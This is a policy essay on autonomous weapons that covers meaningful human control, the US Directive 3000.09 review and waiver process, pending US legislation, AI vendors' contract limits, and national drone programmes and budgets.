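Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "an empty platitude" that only appears to resolve the problem. Two governments could sign a treaty containing the phrase and disagree about whether it prohibited the Harpy. *What is meaningful human control anyway*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that one of the usual conditions for such control, having information about the target, the place and the weapon's effects, adds nothing because commanders already have a legal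 duty to gather it.

The complaint that meaningful human control is redundant is partly right, but existing law doesn't limit the size of an attack. Commanders must inform themselves about "an attack", so if one attack covers a province, they can do much less to inform themselves about each strike. Requiring control over each attack would add something if states also limited an attack's size.

Moyes has a good answer to the charge of vagueness, at least as it applies to the word "meaningful". "Appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" are just as vague, and states would have to define whichever word they chose. An American diplomat who rejects the phrase as vague therefore faces the same problem with his own government's wording. Moyes prefers "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context.

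Open terms are also common in the law of war. The treaties put no number on "excessive" civilian harm or "feasible" precautions, but armies have applied both terms for decades, with manuals, training and court judgments supplying the detail. Several writers have begun to supply similar detail for human control. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) reviewed proposals published between 2013 and 2021 and extracted five core elements, including the user's awareness and the choice of weapon. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a test based on time, geography and discernment.

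*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) proposes "if-then" rules that match the mission and the place to one of Sharkey's levels. Two invented rules illustrate this. If a gun defends a warship against missiles in open ocean, then a supervisor with a veto is enough. If a drone searches for vehicles near a town, then a person must choose each vehicle. Such rules would let a commander rely on the gun, which Sharkey's scale forbids everywhere, without giving the drone the same permission.

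The critics are therefore right that a soldier could not follow "meaningful human control" as an order. The phrase works better as a heading under which states negotiate more specific rules, because it already rules out an operator who merely presses a button and directs attention to information, timing and responsibility. Most of the remaining disagreement concerns weapons like the Harpy, and a state that wants to use them has a reason to leave the standard unsettled.

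State practice can also define an open standard badly. The Norwegian and French manuals already differ on how certain an attacker must be, although both interpret the same duty. If armies routinely approve targets in 20 seconds and call this meaningful control, and no one objects, their practice will weaken the standard. Outsiders can object only to what they know about, and in 2013 Britain published neither its weapon reviews nor its rules of engagement. Practice would define the phrase much better if states published their limits on area, duration and targets, and the time they give each reviewer.

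## How the United States approves autonomous weapons

The United States approves autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive is public, but the government has declined to say which weapons have gone through the approval procedure it sets out. Because the directive is an internal order and not a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

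The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy, and the 2023 directive doesn't use it either. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. It does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but they can apparently exercise some of it while planning an attack, before launch.

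### Which weapons need senior approval

If the Army wants an expendable drone that hunts tanks, its staff must first establish whether the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies. The directive doesn't cover mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones. A drone that a pilot steers to its target through a fibre-optic cable would therefore probably fall outside it, as would software that isn't part of a weapon.

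If the directive applies, the next step depends on how the Army intends to use the drone. The examples in this table are invented, but the answers follow the directive's categories.

| Intended use | Senior approval needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The crew picks one formation of tanks and the drone attacks only those | No | It is semi-autonomous, provided it has no mode intended for autonomous use |
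| The drone attacks any tank of a given model within an area | Yes | A model of tank is a class, so the drone selects the target |
| The same, with an operator who can stop it | Yes | Supervision exempts only certain defensive uses |
| Under supervision, it intercepts missiles in a sudden or massed attack on a crewed base or ship | No | The directive exempts this kind of local defence |
| Under supervision, it protects a deployed uncrewed vehicle by attacking enemy equipment | No | The department added this exemption in 2023 |
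| It guards a base by selecting and attacking people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only equipment |
| It selects vehicles and stops their engines with radio waves | No | The force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and the targets are equipment |

A weapon that selects people therefore needs approval but is not forbidden.

The difference between the first two rows can disappear during a flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At 30 km/h, a tank could have driven 10 km in any direction, leaving the drones more than 300 square kilometres to search. If they attacked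 any tanks they found there, they would be doing much the same as the drone in the second row, which needs senior approval.

The classification also depends on how the Army intends to use the weapon, which may be capable of more. Just Security gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack. An army can therefore avoid the senior review for a drone that might be able to attack by itself, as long as it intends to use the drone only with human approval. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the exempt categories without permission. That protection is weakest when jamming has cut the link to the operator and only a software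 setting prevents an autonomous attack.

The department has to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only if the organisation developing it asks, so that organisation makes the initial judgment.

Critics also say the defensive exemptions could be abused. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles relies heavily on the word "defending". He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them, even though tanks have people inside. The directive does not define "defending", but the exemption does require a supervisor who can stop the robot.

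Breaking Defense also worries that the 2023 exemption for "networked defense" lets a weapon fire after losing contact with a distant supervisor, but this interpretation seems doubtful. The new wording lets the weapon be away from the base it protects, but its operators must still be able to intervene before it does unacceptable damage, even if it fails. The directive counts degraded communications as a failure, so a weapon designed to keep firing when nobody could stop it would be hard to fit into the exemption.

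### Two reviews

A drone that attacks any tank of a given model needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Each group has its own list of things to verify. Neither review applies to laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments, so the Army can build and fly trial versions before seeking approval.

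| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The controls, doctrine and training demonstrably allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use |
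| Use of AI | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles | The weapon's use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

In the first review, officials also check that the drone will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. They also check that its target selection accounts for risks to everything else nearby. Neither point is on the second list, though the tests and the legal review should cover both indirectly.

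The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. This is reasonable, but it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable for each weapon. An approval means little unless it specifies where the Army will use the drone, because the same weapon makes more mistakes among civilian traffic.

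The directive partly deals with this problem. A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Officials would presumably treat most software updates as minor, but the directive gives them no way to measure how substantial a change is. Testers must check that even a minor change has not weakened critical safety features.

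Developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, such as a drone mistaking buses for tanks. The same ability lets them change what the drone attacks, so it matters who decides whether a change is substantial.

### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive both senior reviews in "cases of urgent military need" if any one of the four officials involved asks. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for waivers or require the department to announce them. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping waivers in the revised text and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

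The waiver removes the need for senior approval and the checks that go with it. It doesn't remove the requirements for testing and a legal review, which are in separate sections of the directive. If the Army obtained a waiver for its drone, it would still have to test the drone, but senior officials would no longer have to confirm that it had done so properly.

### Whether the Pentagon has used the procedure

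In 2019, seven years after issuing the directive, the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense suggests that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review or the department had granted waivers. It also reports that even the most advanced American programmes were still experimental in 2023, so they had not reached the point where the first review applies.

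The Pentagon later became less forthcoming. When groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked about past reviews in January 2023, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons. Breaking Defense asked again but had received no reply when it published its article, so the 2019 statement remained the last clear answer.

The directive allows officials to approve offensive, fully autonomous weapons but does not show whether they have. Just Security went further than the text in 2026 when it wrote that a natural reading of the directive is that the American military does not currently authorise such weapons. The article is more careful when it adds that no such deployment has been reported, but that the Pentagon has not directly ruled one out.

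### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review of the directive every year. The department had revised the directive's 2012 version mainly because its own rules require it to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years.

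Hegseth could comply with the memorandum by keeping the senior reviews and adding rules for new kinds of AI, or by eliminating the reviews as an unnecessary barrier. The memorandum does not mention the reviews, the waiver or "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires the new directive to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and to follow the administration's broader AI policy. That policy calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for reliable AI that people can monitor and correct.

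The 2023 directive still seems to be the latest public version as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline for revising it. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new rules might stay secret even if the Pentagon publishes a revised directive.

### Whether approval should be faster

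In his memorandum, Trump blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI while competitors pressed ahead. Hegseth made a similar argument in September, when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

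Supporters of faster approval have a good point that software updates can be urgent. If an enemy starts jamming a new frequency or covering its tanks with netting, soldiers may need new software within weeks, and a drone cannot protect them while its update is awaiting approval in Washington. Delay can also endanger civilians if an army keeps using a less accurate weapon in the meantime.

It is much less clear that the senior reviews have caused such delays. They could not have delayed any weapon by 2019 if none had needed a review by then. The procedure may still have discouraged people from proposing weapons. Paul Scharre, who led work on the 2012 policy, told Breaking Defense that officials hadn't known whom to approach or how to begin a review. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and the advisory working group, and lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24. Michael Klare of the Arms Control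 Association thought the revision made approval easier because project managers could now see what they had to do.

In a letter to the Defense Department, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that a hurried revision might shorten tests, weaken safeguards or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Senator Ruben Gallego's office, 2026). He argued that mistakes could kill American troops, as well as civilians in countries that host American forces, and that those countries' governments might then close their bases or airspace to the United States. He asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

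The Patriot accidents of 2003, caused partly by inadequate training, are a precedent for the friendly fire Gallego warned about. The directive exempts defences like Patriot's supervised automatic mode from senior review, so keeping the reviews would not by itself prevent a similar accident. The testing and training rules matter more here because they also apply to exempt weapons.

The Pentagon may lack the people to apply those rules well. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles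 for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

Ten officials are too few to represent all the projects. Some of the systems were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the directive requires monitoring of any autonomous weapon that goes through the senior review, and it's worrying that some project officials did not know whether to expect monitoring. More testers could shorten the wait without removing any tests. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the administration has instead proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds.

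### What Congress may require

Congress could put the rules in a statute, which the Pentagon could not rewrite by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the annual defence authorization bill, which it finished on 10 June. Most of the wording came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

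The draft would write the existing review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang reports that it would also require autonomous systems to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give the people controlling them enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

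These requirements seem stricter than the 2023 directive, which makes operator supervision a condition of some exemptions but does not require it for every autonomous weapon. A munition like the Harpy that searches for hours out of contact might not comply, because nobody could supervise it or take manual control. Compliance would depend largely on whether a built-in abort rule counted as a way to end an attack.

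An expendable drone would have to transmit its records before it exploded, and jamming can prevent that. Designers could store the target profile and settings at the launch site, but this would not preserve the drone's camera footage.

The committee also wants a central record of failures and near misses, which would give reviewers evidence beyond fatal accidents. Another provision would prohibit autonomous systems and AI from making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

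The House version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. It instructs the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but gives less detail about what the updated directive should contain.

The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. An attempt to begin debate in the Senate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, and the Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026).

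If Congress does not finish work on the two bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both expire. That might help the Senate provisions, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. But a new bill would take months, and the Pentagon could approve weapons under its own rules in the meantime.

### Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons

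Some companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon have set limits on how it may use them. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

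Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. According to an anonymous post on Puresource News, which is weak evidence, the administration cancelled all of Anthropic's federal contracts and called the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and the National Security Agency later received a waiver to use one of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's limit is stricter than the Pentagon's policy. If engineers used Claude to select targets for a drone that then attacked without human approval, the drone would be an autonomous weapon. Senior officials could approve it under the directive, but Anthropic's terms would forbid it.

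The phrase "any lawful use" is looser than the directive. If the Army fielded the drone without the required reviews, it would violate department policy, but the drone's attacks might still comply with the law of war. A company that accepts the phrase is therefore relying on the Pentagon to follow a policy that it can waive and that the president has told it to rewrite.

The government's argument is partly about who should decide. Trump's memorandum emphasises the chain of command from elected leaders to soldiers, and orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a persuasive argument against letting suppliers shut off their software, since soldiers could die if it stopped working during a battle, but it is less persuasive against limits that both sides know about before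 they sign a contract, because the Pentagon can buy a different model for the forbidden task.

The distinction is less clear when a company trains its model to refuse certain requests, because a refusal in the middle of an operation could have the same effect as the company switching the model off. The Pentagon would at least need to know about such refusals in advance and test for them.

One argument for letting suppliers set limits is that a model's developer may know more than the buyer about where the model fails. Companies can also reasonably decline to help with work they consider dangerous or wrong. But a company's refusal can't replace a public rule, because a competitor without the same limit can take the contract, and the company can change its terms without outside approval.

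Trump's memorandum makes it riskier for companies to refuse. It orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the new AI policy, including subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for important missions. The memorandum also tells agencies to obtain models from several suppliers, which makes it easier to replace any company that refuses.

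OpenAI and Google face the same "any lawful use" requirement in any contract they sign under Hegseth's order, but additional wording could still matter. For example, a contract could also say that the model will not direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That clause would rule out very little, though it sounds similar to Anthropic's limit, because the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. If the contract instead required the Pentagon to follow the 2023 version of the directive, weapons using the model would still need the senior reviews even if the Pentagon later loosened the directive, unless the Deputy Secretary waived the reviews.

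## National programmes and their budgets

A government may call a programme autonomous whether the drones it buys fly themselves, follow a target a person has chosen, or choose the target. The useful facts about each programme are which of these functions the machine performs, how far the programme has progressed, what it costs, and what the government says about human control.

Most of the armies involved have already bought weapons that choose their own targets. China, India, South Korea and Turkey have all bought the radar-hunting Harpy. Their newer programmes differ from it mainly in the number of weapons and the variety of objects those weapons can recognise.

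### The United States: from Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. By 2025 it was struggling without steady funding or a permanent home, according to Defense One (2026), and members of Congress were complaining about its slow progress. Although Replicator was advertised as autonomous, one of the few purchases the Pentagon named was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target on a video feed.

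The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) absorbed Replicator in late 2025. It tests drones and control software with the companies that make them. The Air Force runs a separate programme for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The table separates money the programmes have received from money the Pentagon has requested. US fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

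| Programme | Fiscal 2026, received | Fiscal 2027, requested | Fiscal 2027, proposals in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG | $225.9 million | $54.6 billion | Senate appropriators: an additional $3 billion |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | $678 million from a one-off 2025 law, besides annual funds | $2.58 billion | $2.44 billion to $2.58 billion |

Congress had enacted none of the 2027 sums by late November. The aircraft figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), which shows that the House and Senate bills differ very little on them. The DAWG request is much less secure. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of it is in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority.

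By late November, that bill had little chance of passing, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January. President Trump has since urged senators to pass it "IMMEDIATELY". If it fails and Congress adopts the Senate appropriators' $3 billion on top of the regular $1 billion, DAWG would get about 7% of what the Pentagon wanted, which is still about 18 times its 2026 budget.

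Funding for drones takes time to spend, even after it is enacted. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

#### What the money would buy

The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, divides the $53.6 billion into five parts in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026):

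| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems for air, land and sea | $16.9 billion | 31% |
| Defending more than 250 sites against drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying drones under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Software that lets drones work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Training, exercises and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Software accounts for about a twelfth of the total and is the part most likely to change who selects targets. The Pentagon says this money will pay for "intent-based tasking", which presumably means that a commander sets a goal and the drones divide the work among themselves. It does not say publicly whether a person would still assign each target. Further details of the drone programme are classified, as are those of a separate $2.4 billion request for "AI-enabled deterrence".

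The headline increase is also misleading. DAWG's request is about 240 times what it received in 2026, but the group would have up to five years to spend the money, according to a Pentagon official cited in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. Spread evenly over five years, the $53.6 billion comes to $10.7 billion a year, or about 47 times the 2026 sum. The official also said that the request combines all the department's uncrewed efforts for the first time, so some of the increase may be spending that other offices' budgets used to cover.

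The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives a similar total, $54.0 billion, for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", but it covers different spending. It includes $39.2 billion of the drone request, excluding the $14.4 billion for defence against drones, and adds money from elsewhere in the budget. The category also includes aircraft that a person flies by remote control. Either figure would overstate American spending on autonomous weapons, perhaps by a great deal.

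In October, Hegseth described a one-time reconciliation request of roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems. This money is probably already part of the 2027 request, since the official overview includes $53.6 billion of reconciliation funds for the same purpose. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, however, places it outside that request.

#### What American forces already have

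The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, launched in December 2025, aims to acquire about 340,000 small attack drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each, according to ExecutiveGov. At that price, many will probably be simple aircraft that need a pilot or, at most, can follow a target after the pilot has locked on to it.

The Army has delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects" to 11 divisions and three other formations, according to Defense Daily. These are drones that soldiers launch from aircraft, vehicles or the ground to scout, jam or attack, so the total does not show how many are weapons or how many of those are autonomous. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army also wants to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028. The term suggests weapons that do some of the target selection,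 but it does not establish which part of it a person keeps.

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft are further from use. Two competing prototypes first flew in 2025, and the Air Force's chief of staff said in November 2026 that the service had made progress in teaming them with F-22 fighters. Frank Kendall, the previous air force secretary, promised in 2024 that people would always oversee how such aircraft use weapons. That oversight could mean approving each shot or only being able to stop it.

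Hegseth wants to put all these efforts under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the United States spends on the attack. This mission concerns production and price, and the rule on human control still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

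### China: large ambitions and few figures

China announced a defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $250 billion, for 2025. It does not publish a figure for autonomous weapons, and many foreign analysts think the official total leaves out some military spending. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment to estimate that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate covers everything from maintenance software to uncrewed vehicles, leaves out secret contracts and is now several years old, so it cannot be compared directly with the American request for 2027.

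Chinese companies and research institutes have demonstrated swarms in public. In 2017 a state-owned electronics group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together, and in 2020 one of its institutes released a video of a truck firing loitering munitions from a block of 48 tubes. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the armed forces displayed several uncrewed jets, some of which foreign analysts think are meant to accompany crewed fighters.

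Foreign observers can learn from a parade that an airframe exists, but not how many the air force has, what the aircraft's software does or whether a crew approves each attack. The swarm demonstrations are only slightly more informative, because drones can fly in formation and many munitions can be launched at once without any drone selecting a target.

The clearest case of delegated target selection is the Harpy, a munition that homes in on radars and was already on sale in the 1990s. China bought it that decade and later displayed the ASN-301, which looks very similar and also homes in on radars.

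Chinese military writers expect today's warfare, which depends on information networks, to give way to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI takes over much of the analysis and coordination that people do now. The government's 2019 defence white paper said more cautiously that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2017 the researcher Elsa Kania found that some Chinese strategists expected battles to eventually move too fast for people to follow. These writings are good evidence of what officers discuss but weak evidence of what units can do, because military journals publish proposals and speculation as well as doctrine, and authors who want money for a technology have a reason to call it inevitable.

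In 2018 China told diplomats in Geneva that it wanted to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. Such a weapon would be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop, strike indiscriminately and learn to do more than people expected. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban would not cover a swarm with an abort command, and it probably would not cover any weapon China has displayed.

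### Turkey: a disputed drone

The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition with four rotors, made by the Turkish state-linked company STM and in service with the Turkish army. In 2021 a United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that fighters there had faced the Kargu-2 in 2020. The panel called the drone a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. News outlets around the world then reported that a drone might have hunted people by itself for the first time.

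STM's chief executive replied that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. That is a company's claim about its own product, but the panel did not show how any Kargu-2 in Libya had found its target. Both accounts could be accurate if an operator chose the target and the drone finished the attack after losing its link to the operator, as guided drones in Ukraine do.

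A more ambitious Turkish programme is the Kızılelma, an uncrewed combat jet from the private company Baykar. Baykar says it paid for the development itself, and announced in November 2025 that the aircraft had shot down a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile. The announcement is evidence that the test succeeded, but it does not show how much of the engagement the aircraft handled alone. Turkey's government accepts that weapons may act by themselves within limits a person has authorised, a position compatible with both drones.

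### The United Kingdom: a missile that gave a function back

Britain's Brimstone missile is a rare example of a weapon that moved towards more human control. It entered service in 2005 with a radar seeker designed to find armoured vehicles. A pilot could fire it at an area where she expected enemy tanks, and the missile would search for them. British rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to identify the target, so the Ministry of Defence had a laser seeker added to missiles. This seeker follows a laser spot that someone keeps on the chosen vehicle.

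The ministry did this because Brimstone had been designed for use against columns of Soviet-type tanks, but its users in Afghanistan had to hit single vehicles near civilians. The original mode remained available, so it could be used again in a future war against an armoured force without a new weapon.

In its Strategic Defence Review of 2025, the British government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current parliament and about £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. Both sums are planned spending over several years, and the first covers many drones that only observe or carry supplies. The targeting web resembles Maven more than the Harpy because its software would find targets and pass them to people for approval.

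In 2022 the government said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. It declined to define a minimum level of involvement, so the policy allows the required level to differ between Afghanistan and a tank battle.

### South Korea: the gun with two descriptions

South Korea has tested a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed for the demilitarised zone between South and North Korea and presented in 2006. It has a machine gun, day and night cameras, and speech recognition so that it can ask an approaching person for a password. Reports at the time put the price at about $200,000 per unit.

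Hardly anyone is allowed into the zone, so the gun does not need to distinguish soldiers from farmers if its owner treats everyone who comes close as an intruder. This assumption can fail badly, because North Korean soldiers and civilians have crossed the zone to defect, and a frightened defector may not know a password.

Samsung gave conflicting accounts of whether the gun could fire automatically. One of its engineers told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a person should make the final decision to shoot, although the gun also had an automatic mode. In 2010, when the army was testing the guns at the border, a spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that they could not fire automatically. The ICRC later described both modes. Most likely the gun had an automatic mode that the army did not use, but neither statement proves how the guns on the border were set.

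Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that the first version of its sentry gun could fire by itself. The company said it added a safeguard requiring an operator's permission because all its customers had asked for one. This is again only the manufacturer's account, but a company that sells automatic guns has little reason to make up customer demand for such a safeguard.

### India: swarms that report to an operator

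The Indian Army demonstrated a swarm of 75 drones in Delhi in January 2021 and announced in 2022 that its armoured and mechanised units were receiving swarm drones. One reported order, from the Indian start-up NewSpace, was worth about $15 million. According to the army, software on the drones recognises tanks, guns, vehicles and people, and displays them at a control station to help an operator identify and attack them. An operator who attacks people because of the software's label faces the same difficulty as a Ukrainian pilot who accepts a target marked by a square on a screen.

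India has bought about 480 Nagastra-1 loitering munitions from a domestic manufacturer, which says an operator can call off an attack and bring the munition back by parachute. India joined the 2019 Geneva consensus on human responsibility but has published no detailed national policy comparable to the American directive.

### The pressures on human control

Cheap drones are attractive partly because defending against them is expensive. Benjamin Jensen, a CSIS researcher, told Task & Purpose that Iran had used $100,000 drones to destroy radars worth many millions. An army that accepts this reasoning will want many drones, and presumably won't have enough people to control them.

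Swarms create much more pressure to delegate targeting decisions to machines than large stocks of drones do. If American forces used the 340,000 small drones as fast as the Pentagon plans to buy them, they would launch about 466 a day. Fewer than 200 people could do this if they worked in crews of four and each crew launched ten drones a day. But if 1,000 drones reached their targets within an hour and a person needed five minutes to examine each target, the army would need 84 people working throughout that hour. If the same 1,000 drones arrived over a month, one person could examine all the targets in about two weeks of work.

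Staff shortages are a good reason to automate surveillance but a poor reason to automate firing. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000 in 2025, because the country has fewer young men. A sentry gun saves soldiers many hours of watch duty, but automating the decision to shoot saves hardly any time, since intruders are rare and one officer could approve the shots for dozens of guns. The Pentagon has requested almost as much for training and personnel as for the software that lets drones cooperate, so it evidently doesn't expect the machines to work without people soon.

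The war in Ukraine shows that jamming is a better reason to let a drone finish an attack than to let it choose the target. Speed matters most in missile defence. Attackers usually have more time, unless they fear that the other side will act faster.

### Whether this is an arms race

That fear is what most people mean by an arms race in autonomous weapons. In a race, each state buys more because its rival did, and would have bought less otherwise. Several states buying the same thing in the same years is not enough to show a race, because they may each buy it for its usefulness, as most armies did with lorries in the 1930s.

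How strongly states react to each other's purchases also matters. Suppose one state buys 100 extra drones, and each side then responds to the other's latest increase by buying half as many. The responses are 50, 25, 12 and so on, and the two states end up with about 200 extra drones between them. If each side instead buys 20% more than its rival just added, the responses are 120, 144, 173 and so on, and they keep growing until one state runs out of money or changes policy.

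Good evidence that a state is reacting to a rival would include plans that name a particular weapon of the rival's, purchases that follow that weapon's appearance, and a design meant to defeat it. Evidence that the state bought less after its rival unexpectedly cut back would be even better.

The United States provides some evidence that countries spend in reaction to their rivals. The Pentagon presented Replicator as a counter to China, and the Senate Appropriations Committee says that its 2027 bill reflects the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. India and Pakistan are probably a clearer case. They attacked each other with drones in May 2025. An Indian industry group then told Reuters that India might spend up to $470 million on drones over the next one to two years, about three times the earlier rate. The group represents companies that would receive the money, but an increase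 after the attacks would be consistent with a reaction to Pakistan.

Much of the American evidence fits the idea that armies copy what seems to work at least as well as it fits an arms race. When Hegseth announced the new command, he pointed to Ukraine as a lesson in adapting weapons quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, plans to use DAWG's resources against drug traffickers, who are not in an arms race with the Pentagon. It is also implausible that the Chinese threat grew 240-fold between two budgets, as the funding request did. The size of the request and its likely failure seem to depend more on which party controls Congress.

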